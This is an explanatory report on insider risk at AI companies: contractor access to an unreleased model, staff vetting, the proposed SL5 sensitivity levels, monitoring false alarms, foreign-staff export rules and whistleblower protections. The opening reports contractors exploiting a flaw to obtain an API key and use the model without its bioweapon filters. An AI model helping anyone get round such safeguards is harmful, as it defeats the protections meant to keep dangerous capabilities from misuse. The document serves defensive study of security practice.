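Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited its release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) identified the forum as a Discord chat.

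The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

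Anthropic's August report may describe the same incident. In that report, contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The dates fit, but Anthropic's account concerns data-labelling firms and the press reports concern an evaluation contractor, so these could be separate incidents.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the access described in August within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The response began only when an outsider tipped the company off. An expiry date tied to the end of the contract would not have helped, because the contractors were still working for the vendors. A key that worked only for the models in their assignment would have kept them out of Mythos Preview, unless the flaw let them obtain a key with broader access.

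Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. That work began in early April as part of a wider security effort, so it was not simply a response to the contractors. The company was also preparing rules for partners that use Mythos 5, which likewise runs without cyber safeguards.

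## Vetting and monitoring staff

Even after a company limits each employee's access to what their job requires, it still has to trust the people whose jobs require the most access. Klaus Fuchs needed the bomb design for his work, and Linwei Ding needed at least some of the files he copied. A company can vet such people before giving them access and monitor how they use it.

Vetting reduces the risk that each person with access poses, and access limits reduce the number of those people. In the earlier example, 20 people could read the weights, and the chance that at least one was compromised in a year was 18 percent. Cutting the group to ten would lower that chance to just under 10 percent, as would halving the risk that each of the 20 poses. But a company can easily count the people with access, while it can't easily measure how much safer vetting has made them. Vetting also does little about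 stolen passwords.

### What vetting examines

An ordinary background check covers a person's identity, education, past jobs and criminal record. A US security clearance goes much further. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, on subjects including relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with official records and may interview people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the results against published guidelines.

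The depth of the investigation depends on the job. According to the US government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, agencies consider how much damage someone in the position could do. People with a clearance have to keep reporting changes in their lives. These may include foreign travel, foreign contacts, bankruptcy, marriage and arrests, according to FISWG, a Florida group for security staff in the defence industry.

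There is little evidence that these checks predict betrayal. Robert Hanssen began spying three years after he joined the FBI, and Ding's first known upload came about three years after Google hired him. A check at hiring can't detect a motive that develops later. Checks during employment can also fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying for Moscow.

In a 2003 review of lie detectors, the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the examiners raised the threshold until only about 40 innocent people failed, they would miss eight of the ten spies.

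Vetting is more useful for finding problems that already exist, such as a false identity or an undisclosed job with a competitor. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. To catch them, the company needs to establish who an applicant is, which is much easier than predicting what the applicant will do in three years.

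### The SL5 Standard's five levels

The draft SL5 Standard adapts government clearances for private companies. A company gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical systems. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact definitions to a separate document, but the draft sets out the main requirements.

| Level | Screening | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
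|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Same form, deeper and more frequent checks | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper and more frequent again | Closer than SenL-2 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
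| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Closer than SenL-3 | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person rules |
| SenL-5, custodians of model weights | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

Only SenL-5 staff may have unescorted access to the rooms that house protected systems, and two of them must be present at all times.

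Privilege creep could undermine this scheme, because the scheme assigns levels to positions. Suppose a custodian of the weights moves to a SenL-2 job and the company forgets to remove their old permissions. The company would then monitor that person less closely, although they could still copy the weights. It should therefore lower someone's level only after confirming that they no longer have the old access.

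The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, which exclude intelligence files. In what appears to be a later wording of the requirement, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* lets companies either form a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff or use the SenL system. It describes the government partnership as the stronger option, though that may require new laws.

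The draft also leaves open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow enough monitoring. The levels are still a proposal, and no company has published results from using them.

### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring starts with logs, which are computer records of who opened, copied or sent what. One kind of software collects logs from across the company, and another detects confidential data leaving it. A third learns each person's usual activity and flags anything unusual, such as a researcher who normally opens 30 documents a day opening 900 on a Sunday.

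Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious document access by staff, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Ding still uploaded files for almost a year. It isn't publicly known whether Facade flagged him, but software that looks for unusual access will have trouble catching someone who takes files he often opens for work.

NIST's catalogue of security controls notes that lasting resentment and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. It suggests combining personnel records with technical monitoring, but warns that this raises serious privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. Resentment is a weak sign by itself, since most people who resent their managers don't steal anything.

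### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are stealing from it. Its monitoring flags 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average it will flag 4.5 thieves and about 50 innocent people, so only about 8 percent of the people it flags will be thieves.

The chance that a flagged person is a thief is

(0.9 × 5) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.01 × 4,995) ≈ 8 percent.

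The result is so low because innocent people outnumber thieves by 999 to one. Reducing false alarms would raise it a great deal, whereas better detection would hardly change it.

| Thieves detected | False-alarm rate | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |

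These figures are for a single check of everyone. If 1 percent of innocent staff set off an alert every month, investigators would face about 600 false alerts a year and might start closing them without much thought, as support staff did with the alerts about Jérôme Kerviel.

Much lower false-alarm rates may be possible. In a 2024 paper, Google's engineers reported a rate below 0.01 percent for Facade, which would mean less than one false alert in a check of 5,000 people. But a company that sets its threshold high enough to avoid false alarms will usually miss more of the thieves who work slowly.

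An alert is therefore a reason to look further, and a company that suspended everyone it flagged would punish 50 people to stop four or five. An investigator can first check project records to see whether an assignment explains the activity. Rules for specific acts that have few innocent explanations, such as Hanssen's searches of FBI records for his own name and address, also produce fewer false alarms.

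### Theft around resignation

Monitoring is more accurate when it concentrates on people who are more likely to steal. Researchers in the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, who collect insider cases, found that many people who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving their jobs. Many were engineers, scientists or salespeople who took material they used at work, often to a new employer or their own business. The cases include only thieves who were caught, and companies may look harder at people who leave, so the pattern may be weaker among thieves in general.

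Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 staff leave during the year, and that three of the five thieves are among them. If the company used the same software to check only the leavers, it would flag 2.7 thieves and five innocent people on average, so about a third of the alerts would be right. The real share would probably be lower, because leavers often copy personal files or prepare a handover. The company would also miss the two thieves who stay.

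People often take files before they announce that they are leaving, so a check on departing staff has to cover their earlier activity. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li copied its files three days before he resigned. Hanley and Montelibano of the CERT programme proposed in 2011 that companies search a leaver's email from the previous 30 days for large amounts of data sent outside the company. A company can do this only if it has kept the logs, and the search should now also cover uploads to personal storage.

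### Spy-catchers and federal help in 2026

AI companies hired many more people to catch spies in 2026. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives counts from Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring. Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chip maker Nvidia had hired 16. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

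The companies are also looking for more experience. The Chinese article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for three years' experience when it advertised for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024, and now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' and a US security clearance. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

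Staff also get training. The Korea Daily, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's briefings use historical cases of Russian agents trying to seduce American diplomats. Workers at leading AI companies use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. Training can prevent careless leaks and help honest people recognize attempts to recruit them, but it won't stop someone who has already decided to steal.

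Senior executives are hard to protect because they have broad access and few people can overrule them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff raise concerns, an executive may be too attached to a suspected spy to listen. A company can prepare for this by letting its head of security go directly to the board.

The federal government has offered to help AI companies vet staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, so this help is optional for both sides. The memorandum also gives companies no new legal power to investigate their employees.

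Two later federal measures deal mainly with matters other than vetting and monitoring staff. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers.

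### The dispute over foreign staff

On June 12, 2026, BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* puts the length of the shutdown at nineteen days.

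The legal basis for such controls predates AI. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Officials had also considered barring foreign employees of AI companies from frontier models but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

The espionage concern behind these proposals is reasonable. A foreign government may be able to threaten an employee's relatives, or offer the employee money and a prestigious job in their home country. China recruits researchers through state talent programmes, and Ding had applied to one. A private company can learn little about what happens to its employees abroad, so nationality may look like the best warning sign it has.

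But screening by nationality would flag far too many innocent people. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is a thief, and that people from a particular country are ten times as likely to be one. Then 99 of every 100 employees from that country are innocent. Excluding people by nationality would also deprive American companies of much of their talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of the people excluded would go to competitors, including Chinese ones.

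A nationality rule would also miss many insiders. Hanssen, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira were all Americans. Abdulrahman Alfozan is a Saudi national but also a US permanent resident, and permanent residents aren't foreign persons under the export rules.

Just Security proposes vetting staff on their contacts and conduct, with more thorough checks for those whose access could do more harm. For most staff, the company would check only their immigration status and government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test models for weapons-related abilities would also be asked about travel, business ties and contact with foreign officials. The few who can move model weights or switch off safeguards would be checked most closely. US rules on defence exports already use a similar test of "substantive contacts" for some transfers.

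This is a better approach than a ban, but it doesn't remove nationality from the decision. An immigrant who visits their parents abroad every year has regular foreign travel and continuing contacts that an American-born colleague may not have. A fair review would have to distinguish family visits from dealings with a government or a competitor. By law, Chinese nationals may also need individual licences for controlled work, and the defence export rules generally deny them access, so a company may have to keep them out of certain weapons evaluations.

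California law lets job candidates ask for a copy of the report when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

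That would protect the government's sources, but an employee who can't see the evidence can't correct a mistake in it. The federal help with vetting should therefore include an appeal to someone who can see the whole file and wasn't involved in the original decision.

### Monitoring and whistleblowers

An employee collecting evidence of danger can look like one stealing company data. A safety researcher who suspects that a team has hidden a bad test result might open files from a project they don't work on, argue with a manager, save copies and write to a lawyer. Good monitoring software would probably flag all of this. Even if the company never misuses the alerts, staff who know about the monitoring may decide to keep quiet.

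Several laws protect some of these reports. California's SB 53 covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. AI companies may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Other staff rely mainly on California's general protection for employees who report suspected violations of the law.

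Federal trade-secret law also gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

These protections have gaps. A serious danger may not involve any illegal conduct, and the federal immunity doesn't cover giving secrets to a journalist or, as may have happened at OpenAI, to an outside safety organization. An employee who wants to stay within the law needs to know which recipients the immunity covers before sending anything.

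A company can reduce the conflict by letting researchers report evidence without copying it. A researcher could give the name of a suspicious file to an independent safety reviewer who already has permission to open it, and the company would keep its secrets.

The people who run the monitoring need limits too, since they can read almost anyone's messages. They shouldn't have access to the reporting channel. Searching a named employee's messages should require a second person's approval and leave a record. If that employee has recently reported a danger, the approval should come from someone outside the management line they complained about, such as a board member. Otherwise a manager could use an insider-threat investigation to find out who had complained.
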